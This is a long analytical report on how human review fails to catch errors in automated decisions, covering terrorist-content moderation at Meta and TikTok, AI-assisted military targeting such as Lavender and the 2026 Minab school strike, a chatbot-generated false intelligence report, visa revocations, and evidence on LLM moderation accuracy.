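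Sudden surges in content leave moderators even less time for judgement. One interviewee said that the online response to events such as the conflict after 7 October 2023 can overwhelm moderators, who may then remove content almost automatically. This rubber-stamping need not come from automation bias. A moderator who distrusts the software may still approve its flags because she has no time to check them.

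### Review after removal

Moderators sometimes see a post only after software has removed it. One interviewee said that during high-risk events such as protests, a platform may remove everything its software flags as potentially problematic and have people review it afterwards, which can take 24 hours. By then, a call to attend a lawful demonstration may be useless.

Complaints are supposed to catch the remaining mistakes, and the DSA requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on them. But interviewees described companies where the same moderator, or the same software, both removes a post and decides the complaint about it. At some companies, if nobody reviews a complaint within a set period, such as 48 hours, the system closes the case without restoring the post. Platforms also treat terrorism as a particularly severe violation and may block the whole account immediately, which can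 make it hard for the user to complain.

### The platforms' account, and doubts about adding people

Staff of large platforms were more reassuring, telling FRA that their companies have robust human moderation, with experts in different fields who deal with terrorist content. They said that a person generally assesses a suspected post before the company removes it, except for hash matches. This is compatible with the other interviews, because a company can employ excellent specialists who never see most of what its software flags. At a smaller company, one person may cover terrorism along with several other duties.

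Some interviewees questioned the push for human moderation. They wanted companies to first provide enough staff, decent working conditions and proper guidance. Moderators who work for contractors are often poorly paid, repeatedly exposed to traumatic material and given little support, which harms them and probably makes their decisions worse. One interviewee thought the software produced only slightly more false positives than the moderators.

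That comparison is an impression, but it points to a weakness in the case for adding reviewers. A second check removes errors only if the reviewer makes different mistakes from the classifier. A reviewer with 15 seconds may notice little besides the black flag, and so misjudge the same news clips as the classifier.

A moderator's mistake can make a classifier look more accurate than it is. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, a response to its Oversight Board, explains that the company automatically reassesses the accuracy of many classifiers after each human review. If a rushed moderator confirms a wrong flag, this process may count the flag as correct. Meta also has a quality-assurance team that audits moderators' decisions, which should expose some of these errors if the auditors have more time than the moderators did.

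### A wrong image in the database

In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest, in which three officers beat a person lying on the ground. Meta's software removed the post 16 months later. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a human reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a hash database of material linked to criminal organisations, and the software had matched the post to that image.

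As a safeguard, Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an image is added to a database of this kind. If reviewers followed this rule here, two people made the same mistake. When the user appealed, Meta kept the post down but changed the reason from dangerous organisations to incitement to violence. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

Users appealed against 215 removals of the cartoon, and human reviewers correctly upheld 210 of those appeals, or about 98%. But each successful appeal restored only one post and left the image in the database, where it could cause further removals. The spike in successful appeals also triggered an alert to Meta's engineers at about the time the software removed this user's post. The company still hadn't taken the image out of the database a month later, when the Board took up the case.

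The reviewers who handled the appeals had enough information and competence to see the error, but they apparently had no way to correct its source. Meta reversed the remaining removals only after the Board selected the case. It barred the Board from publishing how many there had been, so the number of users who never appealed the cartoon's removal remains secret. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes a better arrangement, in which alerts go to operations teams who can remove a wrong entry and add the image to a list of images for the software to ignore.

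### Two reviewers, and 45 chances to be wrong

According to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), moderators reviewed only two of the 45 automated flags on the Pakistani politician's video. The second moderator decided that the post incited violence, but it ultimately stayed up.

The video stayed up because the news outlet's account belonged to cross-check, a Meta programme that gives certain accounts an extra review. That review brought in the experts, who decided that Meta's rules allowed the post. The Board agreed, because the outlet was informing the public and the politician was speaking figuratively. If an ordinary user had posted the same video, the second moderator's mistake would probably have been enough to remove it.

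Repeated flags make such a mistake more likely. Suppose each moderator independently has a 10% chance of wrongly removing a lawful post, and any removal is final. The post has an 81% chance of surviving two reviews, but less than a 1% chance of surviving 45. Because a decision to leave a post up lasts only until the next flag, repeated reviews can make the system unreliable even when each moderator is fairly accurate.

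Moderators can also agree on the wrong decision. Two moderators found that a news post about the Taliban violated Meta's rules, but the Oversight Board concluded that Meta's exception for reporting applied. Meta told the Board that it couldn't explain the two errors. Its moderators had to classify the violation but didn't have to record any other reasons. Meta's policy was to remove a post if the user's intention was unclear, which put ordinary journalism at particular risk because a neutral news report often gives no sign of what its writer thinks of the group.

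### Unequal errors in Arabic and Hebrew

Rushed review affects some users more than others. The best-documented example is Meta's moderation during the fighting in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, which the consultancy BSR examined at Meta's request. BSR had access to internal data, interviewed Meta's staff and affected people, and published its findings in September 2022.

BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, after adjusting for the number of speakers of each language in the region. Meta's software also flagged potentially violating Arabic posts at a much higher rate than Hebrew ones. BSR attributed this largely to Meta's rules on organisations that governments had designated as terrorist, and to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. No one knew how much violating material each group had posted, so BSR couldn't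 say what the right removal rate was for either language.

BSR suggested that Meta investigate two possible causes of the wrongful removals. The Arabic classifiers may have made more errors on Palestinian dialect, and the posts they flagged may have gone to moderators who didn't understand that dialect. If both happened, moderators were least able to catch the classifiers' errors in the dialect where those errors were more common. Meta also had too few Arabic and Hebrew speakers to handle the number of cases, which reached ten times the usual level on peak days.

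A person, rather than software, made one of the most damaging errors. An employee at a contractor was updating a list of blocked hashtags from US Treasury data, which included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. The employee added #AlAqsa, which Instagram and Facebook users commonly use for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Israeli police had entered the mosque during prayers a few days before users reported the block. The employee had matched a name without checking what it referred to, an error people expect of crude software.

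Wrongful removals also had lasting effects. Meta gives users "strikes" for violations, which can make an account harder to find or reduce the reach of its posts. A successful appeal cancels the strike, but users who hadn't appealed still had their strikes when BSR wrote its report.

Meta has since acted on one of the suspected causes. In its last update on the review, Meta (2025) reports that in November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis, it launched a system that identifies Arabic dialects and sends posts to the moderators most likely to understand them. Meta expects the system to reduce errors but gives no error rates from before and after the change. Citing other priorities and limited resources, it dropped BSR's proposals to tell users more precisely how a post broke the rules and to track hate speech by the group it targets.

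### When the rule itself is wrong

The Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", can praise a terrorist, but it can also refer to a soldier, an accident victim or someone who died in a natural disaster. Meta nevertheless treated every use of the word for a person on its list of dangerous individuals as a violation. The usual exceptions for news, neutral discussion and condemnation didn't apply, so better dialect skills wouldn't have helped reviewers.

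Meta told its Oversight Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It also accepted that it was removing posts, particularly by Arabic speakers, that neither praised anyone nor contributed to a risk of harm. In *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"*, published in March 2024, the Board called for an end to the blanket ban on using the word for designated individuals. It proposed that Meta remove such posts only if they broke another rule or contained a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon or a reference to a designated attack, and that the exceptions apply even then.

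Suppose a reporter writes that a dead commander's family called him a shaheed. A moderator could understand the dialect, identify the newspaper, spend ten minutes on the post and conclude that it was ordinary journalism, but Meta's old rule still required her to remove it. Any accuracy audit would have counted the removal as correct, because auditors measure whether moderators follow the rules. Meta had known of the problem since at least 2020, when it began an internal reassessment that ended without agreement. In July 2024 it committed to adopting the Oversight Board's proposal in full, after testing it on real posts.

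### Lost evidence and missed threats

Some of the material that moderators wrongly remove is evidence of crimes. Armed groups film their own atrocities, and witnesses post footage of attacks. Interviewees told FRA that removals had disrupted the work of people who document human rights abuses, and that the removed material included footage that could help bring the perpetrators of war crimes and genocide to justice. FRA refers to the work of the Syrian Archive, a project of Mnemonic, and to a 2023 BBC investigation into the removal of footage from the war in Ukraine.

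A moderator may remove evidence while applying the rules correctly, since a platform can ban graphic violence even when it is useful as evidence. The company may keep a copy, but investigators can hardly request a video they don't know existed. For the same reason, nobody can say how much evidence has disappeared. The risk is probably greatest when hash matching blocks a file at upload, because archivists have no chance to save it.

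People also stop posting. Interviewees described migrants who avoid certain subjects or disguise words to get past moderation, and users who are afraid to mention Hezbollah when discussing the war in Lebanon. FRA acknowledges that this effect is hard to measure.

Moderation also misses terrorist and violent material. During the 2021 crisis, BSR found incitement to violence against Israelis and praise of Hamas that Meta had failed to remove. This happened more with Hebrew content, largely because Meta had no Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the preceding weeks. Meta wrongly removed content and missed violations in both Arabic and Hebrew, so moderating more or less strictly would not have solved its problem.

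FRA's interviewees were also worried about neglect of far-right material. Platforms rely on official lists of terrorist groups, which contain far more jihadist organisations than far-right ones. Platforms remove a smaller share of the right-wing terrorist material reported to them than of the jihadist material, according to data FRA cites from Tech Against Terrorism, which alerts platforms to such content. Moderators whose training covers only obvious signs are poorly prepared for the coded language that much of the far right uses.

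Missed threats are harder to count than wrongful removals, because nobody who posts a recruitment video will complain that it is still online.

### Staff cuts since 2025

FRA finished its interviews in January 2025, and the largest platforms have since cut their moderation teams considerably. TikTok laid off staff in Singapore and Indonesia in February 2025. *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports another round in July 2026, which also reached Malaysia and Europe. According to *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026), TikTok and Meta laid off hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain as they turned to AI and moved some of the work elsewhere. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes dismissed TikTok moderators who were still contesting their removal in November.

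Meta announced the more radical change in March 2026, when it said that it would rely less on outside moderators and more on AI, including new tools built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Two months later it cut 8,000 jobs across the company, including some in the teams that deal with abuse of its platforms (APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* discusses the likely effects there). By June AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). That headline refers to staff, but The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a plan for AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for specific formats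 by the end of the year, which isn't the same as dismissing 90% of the staff.

Automation could in principle give the remaining moderators more time per item. Suppose a team whose moderators spend 15 seconds on each item loses two-thirds of its staff. If AI handles half of the team's work, the time per item falls to 10 seconds, but if it handles 90%, the time rises to 50 seconds. However, the items left for people will presumably be the difficult ones, for which even 50 seconds may be too little.

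Employees' accounts suggest that the extra time hasn't materialised. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a November Guardian report in which one employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their people. Others complained that the AI missed nuance, especially outside English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. The accounts are anonymous and come from people whose colleagues had lost their jobs, but who know the system from the inside.

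*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reproduces the test results Meta gave in reply. On average, its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing the rules and found 10% more violations. This is a serious argument for automation, especially when the alternative is a moderator with 15 seconds. But Meta didn't say in its statement how long the human reviewers had, so we can't tell from the tests whether AI would also beat moderators who had enough time.

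### Appeal figures and averages

The DSA requires platforms to publish information on how they use automated moderation and how many complaints led them to reverse a decision. Reversals help to find particular faults, as they should have with the Colombian cartoon, but they are a poor measure of overall accuracy. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 100 users appeal, and moderators correctly restore 60 of their posts. The platform made at least 60 mistakes, and it made 9,960 if every unchallenged removal was also wrong. A company that closes unanswered complaints after 48 hours would report fewer reversals without making fewer mistakes.

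Reports under the Terrorist Content Regulation have further gaps. FRA found that platforms define terrorist content differently and don't break their figures down by region or language. One interviewee complained that companies "hide behind the global average". Many reports also don't clearly separate removals of terrorist content from removals in broader categories such as violent content.

A lower average error rate can hide worse moderation in some languages. Suppose a company's human moderators are wrong about 10% of posts in every language, while its AI is wrong about 8% of posts in the languages it handles well and 15% in the rest. If the languages it handles well make up 90% of posts, the AI's overall error rate is 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the humans'. The company could truthfully report an improvement even though speakers of the remaining languages faced 50% more mistakes than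 before.

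## How review fails in counterterrorism and targeting

Some Israeli officers have described approving names for bombing in about 20 seconds. Unlike the wrongful removal of a post, an air strike can't be reversed, so officers might be expected to take much longer over a target than moderators take over a post.

Review can also fail when the reviewer examines the evidence. An officer may compare a target with a database entry that is years out of date, or act on an intelligence report without knowing that a chatbot supplied its main claim. The best-documented cases of both failures come from the United States' war with Iran in 2026. That was a war between states, not a counterterrorism operation, but reviewers had the same task of deciding whether a claim that had passed through software was good enough to act on.

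### Lavender and the 20-second check

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, described Lavender, software the Israeli army used to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. By their account, the software learned the characteristics of known militants, such as their phone use and contacts, and scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled those militants. At its peak, it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

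About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that roughly 90% were correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen a name. One officer, who described himself as a "stamp of approval", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

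The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the software had made a mistake. Listening for a woman's voice could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his brother. It also could not catch some of the other errors the officers described, in which Lavender marked police officers, civil-defence workers or men who shared a militant's name.

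One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. At ten minutes a name, the review would take about 6,170 hours, or roughly three years of 40-hour weeks. If the sample's 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. This figure doesn't estimate how many people the army wrongly killed, because the army didn't strike everyone on the list. It also depends on who counts as a militant, and one source said the number of names rose and fell as commanders moved the threshold.

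Each mistake could kill more than one person. Abraham's sources said the army usually struck these men at home, and two sources said that in the first weeks of the war it accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. With a 10% error rate, which might be tolerable in a spam queue, a reviewer who approved ten names could expect one to be wrong, and the families of all ten were at risk.

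The army rejected this account. It said it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that the system was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. According to the army, the database was not a list of people it could attack, and analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that it met the requirements of international law.

Some of this disagreement is about wording. Both descriptions could fit a database that combines intelligence sources and ranks people by the result. The army's statement also sets out what analysts were supposed to do, while the officers described what they did. The army could have required an independent examination even if officers' checks took only 20 seconds. But the two sides do contradict each other on whether the army told officers they could skip the examination. The accounts of six people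 with first-hand experience are substantial evidence, though all six are anonymous and spoke to the same journalist. The Guardian's coverage isn't independent confirmation, because +972 had shared the accounts with it (Fortune, 2024).

If the officers are right, automation bias is not the main explanation. They knew the error rate, and some knew their check was superficial. Their commanders had decided that speed mattered more than catching the remaining mistakes, at least for junior militants, so even an officer with perfect judgement and no undue trust in the software would have had little chance to use that judgement.

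### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. President Trump initially blamed Iran. Within two weeks, reporters learned that a preliminary American military investigation pointed to the United States.

Counts of the dead differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, gives an estimate of 120 children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article based on Bloomberg's reporting, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, counts at least 165 schoolchildren, teachers and parents. Iranian state media gave the highest of these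 figures, 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT.

The United States had once classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated its entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

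A reviewer who compared the building's coordinates with its database entry would have found that they matched. The same problem arises with the airline passenger whose details all match an alert that prosecutors forgot to cancel. To find the error, someone had to ask how old the information was and look for a newer source. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common, but that the imagery a targeter receives is "just the start" of the work.

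The military has an optional procedure for this kind of check, called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command, which ran the operation, reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone started the vetting process. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

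Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said this contributed directly to the Minab strike.

### Was AI at fault in Minab?

The suspicion falls on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps officers select targets. It ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers but doesn't directly create targets. These descriptions might refer to the same work, since a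 point of interest becomes a target once an officer accepts it.

American officials told The New York Times in March that they thought the error was an ordinary human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Palantir and Anthropic have an interest in these answers, and the officials spoke less than two weeks after the strike.

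By September the internal review appeared more critical of the technology. Erfan, citing Bloomberg, reports that investigators listed overreliance on AI as a contributing factor, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. His headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", overstates this finding by leaving out the other factors. The Pentagon hadn't published the review.

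AI almost certainly didn't create the original mistake. The database entry was wrong before the war and would also have misled someone working without AI. But AI could have contributed by producing targets faster than people could recheck them. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Military Times, which cites The Washington Post. If each target took an hour to check, the work would occupy 125 people for an eight-hour shift. However, planners may have prepared many of these targets months earlier, so we can't infer from the pace of the strikes how long anyone had to examine this one.

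The ignored alerts also make overreliance harder to identify. If CNN's sources are right, the software showed people alerts that their information was old, and they went ahead anyway, which is almost the opposite of following a machine too readily. But an officer might dismiss an alert because he trusts the rest of the system to have removed the bad targets. Records of who opened the entry for the school, whether an alert appeared on it and what the officer did next would help a lot in determining whether officers relied too much on the system.

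Those records remain secret. KEYT reports that the investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and that an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Until it does, accounts of the investigators' conclusions depend on leaks.

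### A false report about a Chinese ship

In a second case from the same war, the error was in the inference, not in the data as it had been in Minab. In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulating in the American military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

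An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

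Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it. They called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon didn't comment.

There was a human in the loop from the beginning, since the analyst chose the question, read the answer and decided to pass it on. But the people who received the report didn't know, as the analyst did, that the claim came from a chatbot. An officer who sees a chatbot's answer on a screen knows that he should check it. If he sees the same claim in the usual report format, he will reasonably assume that a trained person has compared it with the sources. The readers of this report probably made that assumption,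 whereas one participant in Li and colleagues' experiment assumed that AI had done the checking.

Adding more reviewers wouldn't necessarily have helped. One officer who opened the manifest would have been a better safeguard than five who approved the report because they assumed the analyst had checked it. With those five, the file would show six approvals, including the analyst's, even though nobody had checked the cargo.

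This is the only one of these military cases in which review worked, though it did so late. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the error, but CNN's report, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), says other officials found it when they "dug deeper". The claim was so alarming that somebody was likely to check it again before the boarding. A false report that a ship was carrying ordinary contraband might have attracted much less attention, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often such errors occur.

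The Pentagon's principles require personnel to exercise appropriate judgement when using AI. According to Schuler, CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. An officer who receives a report from another command may therefore have no way of knowing how it was checked.

### "Catch and Revoke"

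Reviewers in civilian agencies have more time than officers in a war. The people they review can also go to court, which makes it possible to compare what officials said about a programme with what they later said under oath.

Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department was starting a programme called "Catch and Revoke" to cancel the visas of foreign students who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Senior officials told Axios that the programme would include AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. An AI system doing this work would have to distinguish support for Hamas from sympathy for Palestinians, criticism of Israel and reporting on the war.

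The court record contains much more about what people did than about AI. In *AAUP v. Rubio*, a lawsuit by university professors' associations, officials testified in July 2025 about how the government had selected students and academics for possible deportation. Peter Hatch, an intelligence official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), said a special team had worked through more than 5,000 names and written 100 to 200 reports. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that lists people it accuses of hatred towards Israel, Jews or the United States. Hatch said his staff didn't treat the site as authoritative and verified its information themselves.

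In the cases the trial examined, the first "flag" often came from a website that people had compiled, and human analysts did the checking. AI may still have played a part, because the State Department may have run other searches. Neither Axios's report nor Hatch's testimony shows how many visas the department revoked because of an AI flag, or how often such flags were wrong. This evidence therefore doesn't prove that the programme's AI wrongly identified students as Hamas supporters.

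The case of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, shows that a check can find no evidence against someone and still not protect them. She had co-written an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to calls for it to divest from companies with ties to Israel. The State Department wrote in a memo that it had no evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity or publicly supported a terrorist organisation, The Washington Post reported in April 2025. The department then revoked her visa anyway, using a broader discretionary power. Immigration agents arrested her on the street, and she spent about six weeks in detention.

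The reviewer in Öztürk's case looked for evidence and correctly reported finding none. That should have ended a search for supporters of terrorism, but it didn't decide the outcome. More time or a better classifier wouldn't have helped Öztürk, just as better knowledge of Arabic wouldn't have helped moderators who had to apply Meta's old rule on "shaheed".

A separate ICE operation that spring came closer to rubber-stamping, although it used an ordinary database search rather than AI. Officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through a national crime database and got roughly 6,400 hits. ICE then terminated thousands of students' records in the system that tracks their legal status. Some of the students had only minor traffic offences or dismissed charges. Andre Watson, an ICE official, told a court in April 2025 that 10 to 20 employees had worked on the search. Judge Ana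 Reyes remarked that the government could have avoided the whole problem if someone had paused to look. By then the government had begun restoring the records.

A correct match in that database was not in itself a reason to end someone's studies, because the search showed only that the person had come into contact with the police. Someone had to read each file to find out what had happened afterwards. Divided among 20 employees, the 6,400 hits would have come to 320 files each, or a few weeks' work at half an hour a file. No emergency comparable to Gaza or the first day of the Iran war prevented such a review.

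### Who takes the blame

M.C. Elish, one of the two researchers behind the term "liability sponge", uses a related image in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although the automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand in such conditions.

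The analyst who wrote the report on the Chinese ship is an obvious candidate for this role. The analyst bears some blame for using a chatbot twice on a question that could lead to an armed boarding. But in January the Pentagon's leadership had set out to put AI models "directly in the hands" of three million personnel, in the words of a memo that The Jerusalem Post quotes from CNN. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office responsible for overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Punishing one analyst would leave the next with the same tools and no common standard for checking what the tools produce.

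It is easier to hold commanders responsible for Minab without creating a moral crumple zone, because under American doctrine they decide whether to strike, and they could have insisted on vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. The analyst who recorded the changes in 2019 did the job properly, and a junior officer who received the old entry on the first day may have had no practical way to find that note.

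People can also shift blame to the machine. Blaming the AI would spare the commanders who ignored warnings and the officials who left two databases unconnected for years, while blaming human error would spare Palantir and whoever decided how fast the system should run. So far nobody has had to choose publicly between these explanations. At a hearing in May, Representative Adam Smith asked the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, why the United States hadn't accepted responsibility, according to Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*. The Israeli army's denial also deflects blame over Lavender, because if analysts examined every target independently, nobody has to answer for a policy of skipping that examination.

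Responsibility went furthest up the hierarchy in *AAUP v. Rubio*. In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that the secretaries of state and homeland security, Marco Rubio and Kristi Noem, had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for their pro-Palestinian speech. He held the secretaries responsible rather than the analysts who compiled the reports. He could trace the decisions to the secretaries because officials had to testify about who had asked for the names, who had checked them and who had signed.

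## Should AI complement human judgement or replace it?

People draw opposite conclusions from failures like these. Some want to give reviewers the time and authority to do their job, while others would let software decide wherever it makes fewer mistakes. The usual position on terrorist content is that AI should complement human judgement and not replace it. The argument has four premises:

1. Machines misread context.
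2. People can supply the context that machines miss.
3. A person and a machine together therefore decide better than either alone.
4. Decisions that restrict someone's liberty, speech or life need a person who can answer for them.

Macdonald and colleagues make this case for Tech Against Terrorism Europe, an EU-funded project that helps platforms comply with the Terrorist Content Regulation. They think effective moderation cannot be fully automated, and want people and tools to play "complementary roles". In a statement published by Swansea University, where he is a law professor, Macdonald called automated tools essential because of the volume of posts, but warned that this must not obscure the importance of human review.

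The premise about accountability could be true even if people make the decisions worse, so each premise needs its own test.

### Do machines still misread context?

Macdonald and colleagues' evidence on classifiers dates from 2023 or earlier. They cite leaked Facebook documents from 2021 indicating that 77% of the Arabic posts the company had removed for promoting terrorism should have stayed up. Classifiers of that generation mostly learned which words and images had appeared in earlier terrorist posts. A classifier trained while an armed group held a town might treat the town's name as a sign of extremism long after the group had left.

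A large language model can instead read a platform's written policy, including its exemptions, and apply it to a new post. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network moderated by both software and people. Two researchers labelled every post, and a third settled their disagreements. The table shows results for 1,000 posts drawn at random. The researchers judged 2.7% of these harmful.

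| | Harmful posts found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's existing system | 12% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 55% |

Gemini 3.5 found more than five times as many harmful posts as Bluesky's system, but nearly half its flags were wrong. A platform that worries mainly about removing lawful speech might reasonably prefer Bluesky's system. These figures are imprecise because only about 27 of the posts were harmful. None of the models flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified news outlets, universities and similar organisations. When the researchers added detailed rules to a short list of definitions, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and their overall scores improved.

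*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results from a harder test. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from one day in September 2022. GPT-5.1, working from a one-page definition of hate speech, had to flag a great many harmless tweets to catch most of the hateful ones. The best older classifier for each language also did badly. On a scale where 1 means that every hateful tweet ranks above every harmless one, the scores ranged from 0.31 in French to 0.02 in Turkish, with 0.11 in English and 0.08 in Arabic.

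Part of the difference between the two studies comes from the base rate. Only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, about a ninth of the share of harmful posts in the Bluesky sample. The same false-positive rate would therefore produce about nine times as many wrong flags per harmful post. The Bluesky test also included easier categories, such as pornography, and gave the models fuller instructions.

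Models with similar average scores can make opposite mistakes. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic dialects, found that GPT-5.6 Terra could wrongly flag religious discussion of modesty, while smaller models trained for the task could miss subtler prejudice. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared language models on seven sets of harmful and harmless text. One model flagged 85% of the harmless items, and another missed 54% of the harmful ones.

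None of these tests covers terrorist content as EU law defines it, which often can't be identified from the text alone. *XGUARD* (2025), a benchmark for extremist text, uses worked examples to teach a model to grade severity from 0 to 4. One example, "Join the resistance! We are organizing a plan to take down the regime", gets a 4. Whether it meets the EU's definition would depend on the regime, the group and the plan, none of which the example specifies. This kind of mistake comes more from missing information than from poor reading, and a platform could give the account's history to a model, just as it could to a moderator. Machines still misread context, but the evidence from older classifiers overstates how often this is unavoidable.

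### Can people supply what machines miss?

People can, if they have enough time and knowledge. The moderator who checked the news clip supplied exactly the context that the classifier lacked.

Even careful people disagree about how to label posts. Tonneau and colleagues had three trained native speakers label each tweet and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement was 0.50 for hate speech and 0.71 for adult content, and they agreed most about the most extreme hate. Majumdar and colleagues reached 0.81 on the Bluesky posts, but they had studied the policy closely, and many of their posts were clear cases.

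It is not unusual for two moderators to reach opposite conclusions, as they did about the Pakistani politician's speech. Such disagreement makes one moderator's decision weak evidence of what the rule requires. It doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because a vague rule may have no single right answer for a borderline post.

It also limits what we can learn from testing the models. These benchmarks treat human labels as the truth, so a model loses points when it is right and most annotators are wrong. The tests can show that models fall short of careful annotators, but not whether they are better or worse than moderators working at normal speed. Meta's internal tests, which favoured its AI, may have made that comparison, but the company didn't say how much time its reviewers had.

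### Do the two together decide better than either alone?

Let *H* be the accuracy of a person working alone, *M* the machine's, and *T* the accuracy of the two together. They achieve complementarity if

*T* > max(*H*, *M*)

so the combination has to beat whichever of the two is better. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which uses this kind of definition, adds that the pair may reach an answer neither had proposed. A weaker standard, *T* > *H*, requires only that the machine helps the person. Researchers call this human augmentation, and it is easy to mistake for complementarity when a study doesn't report how the machine did alone.

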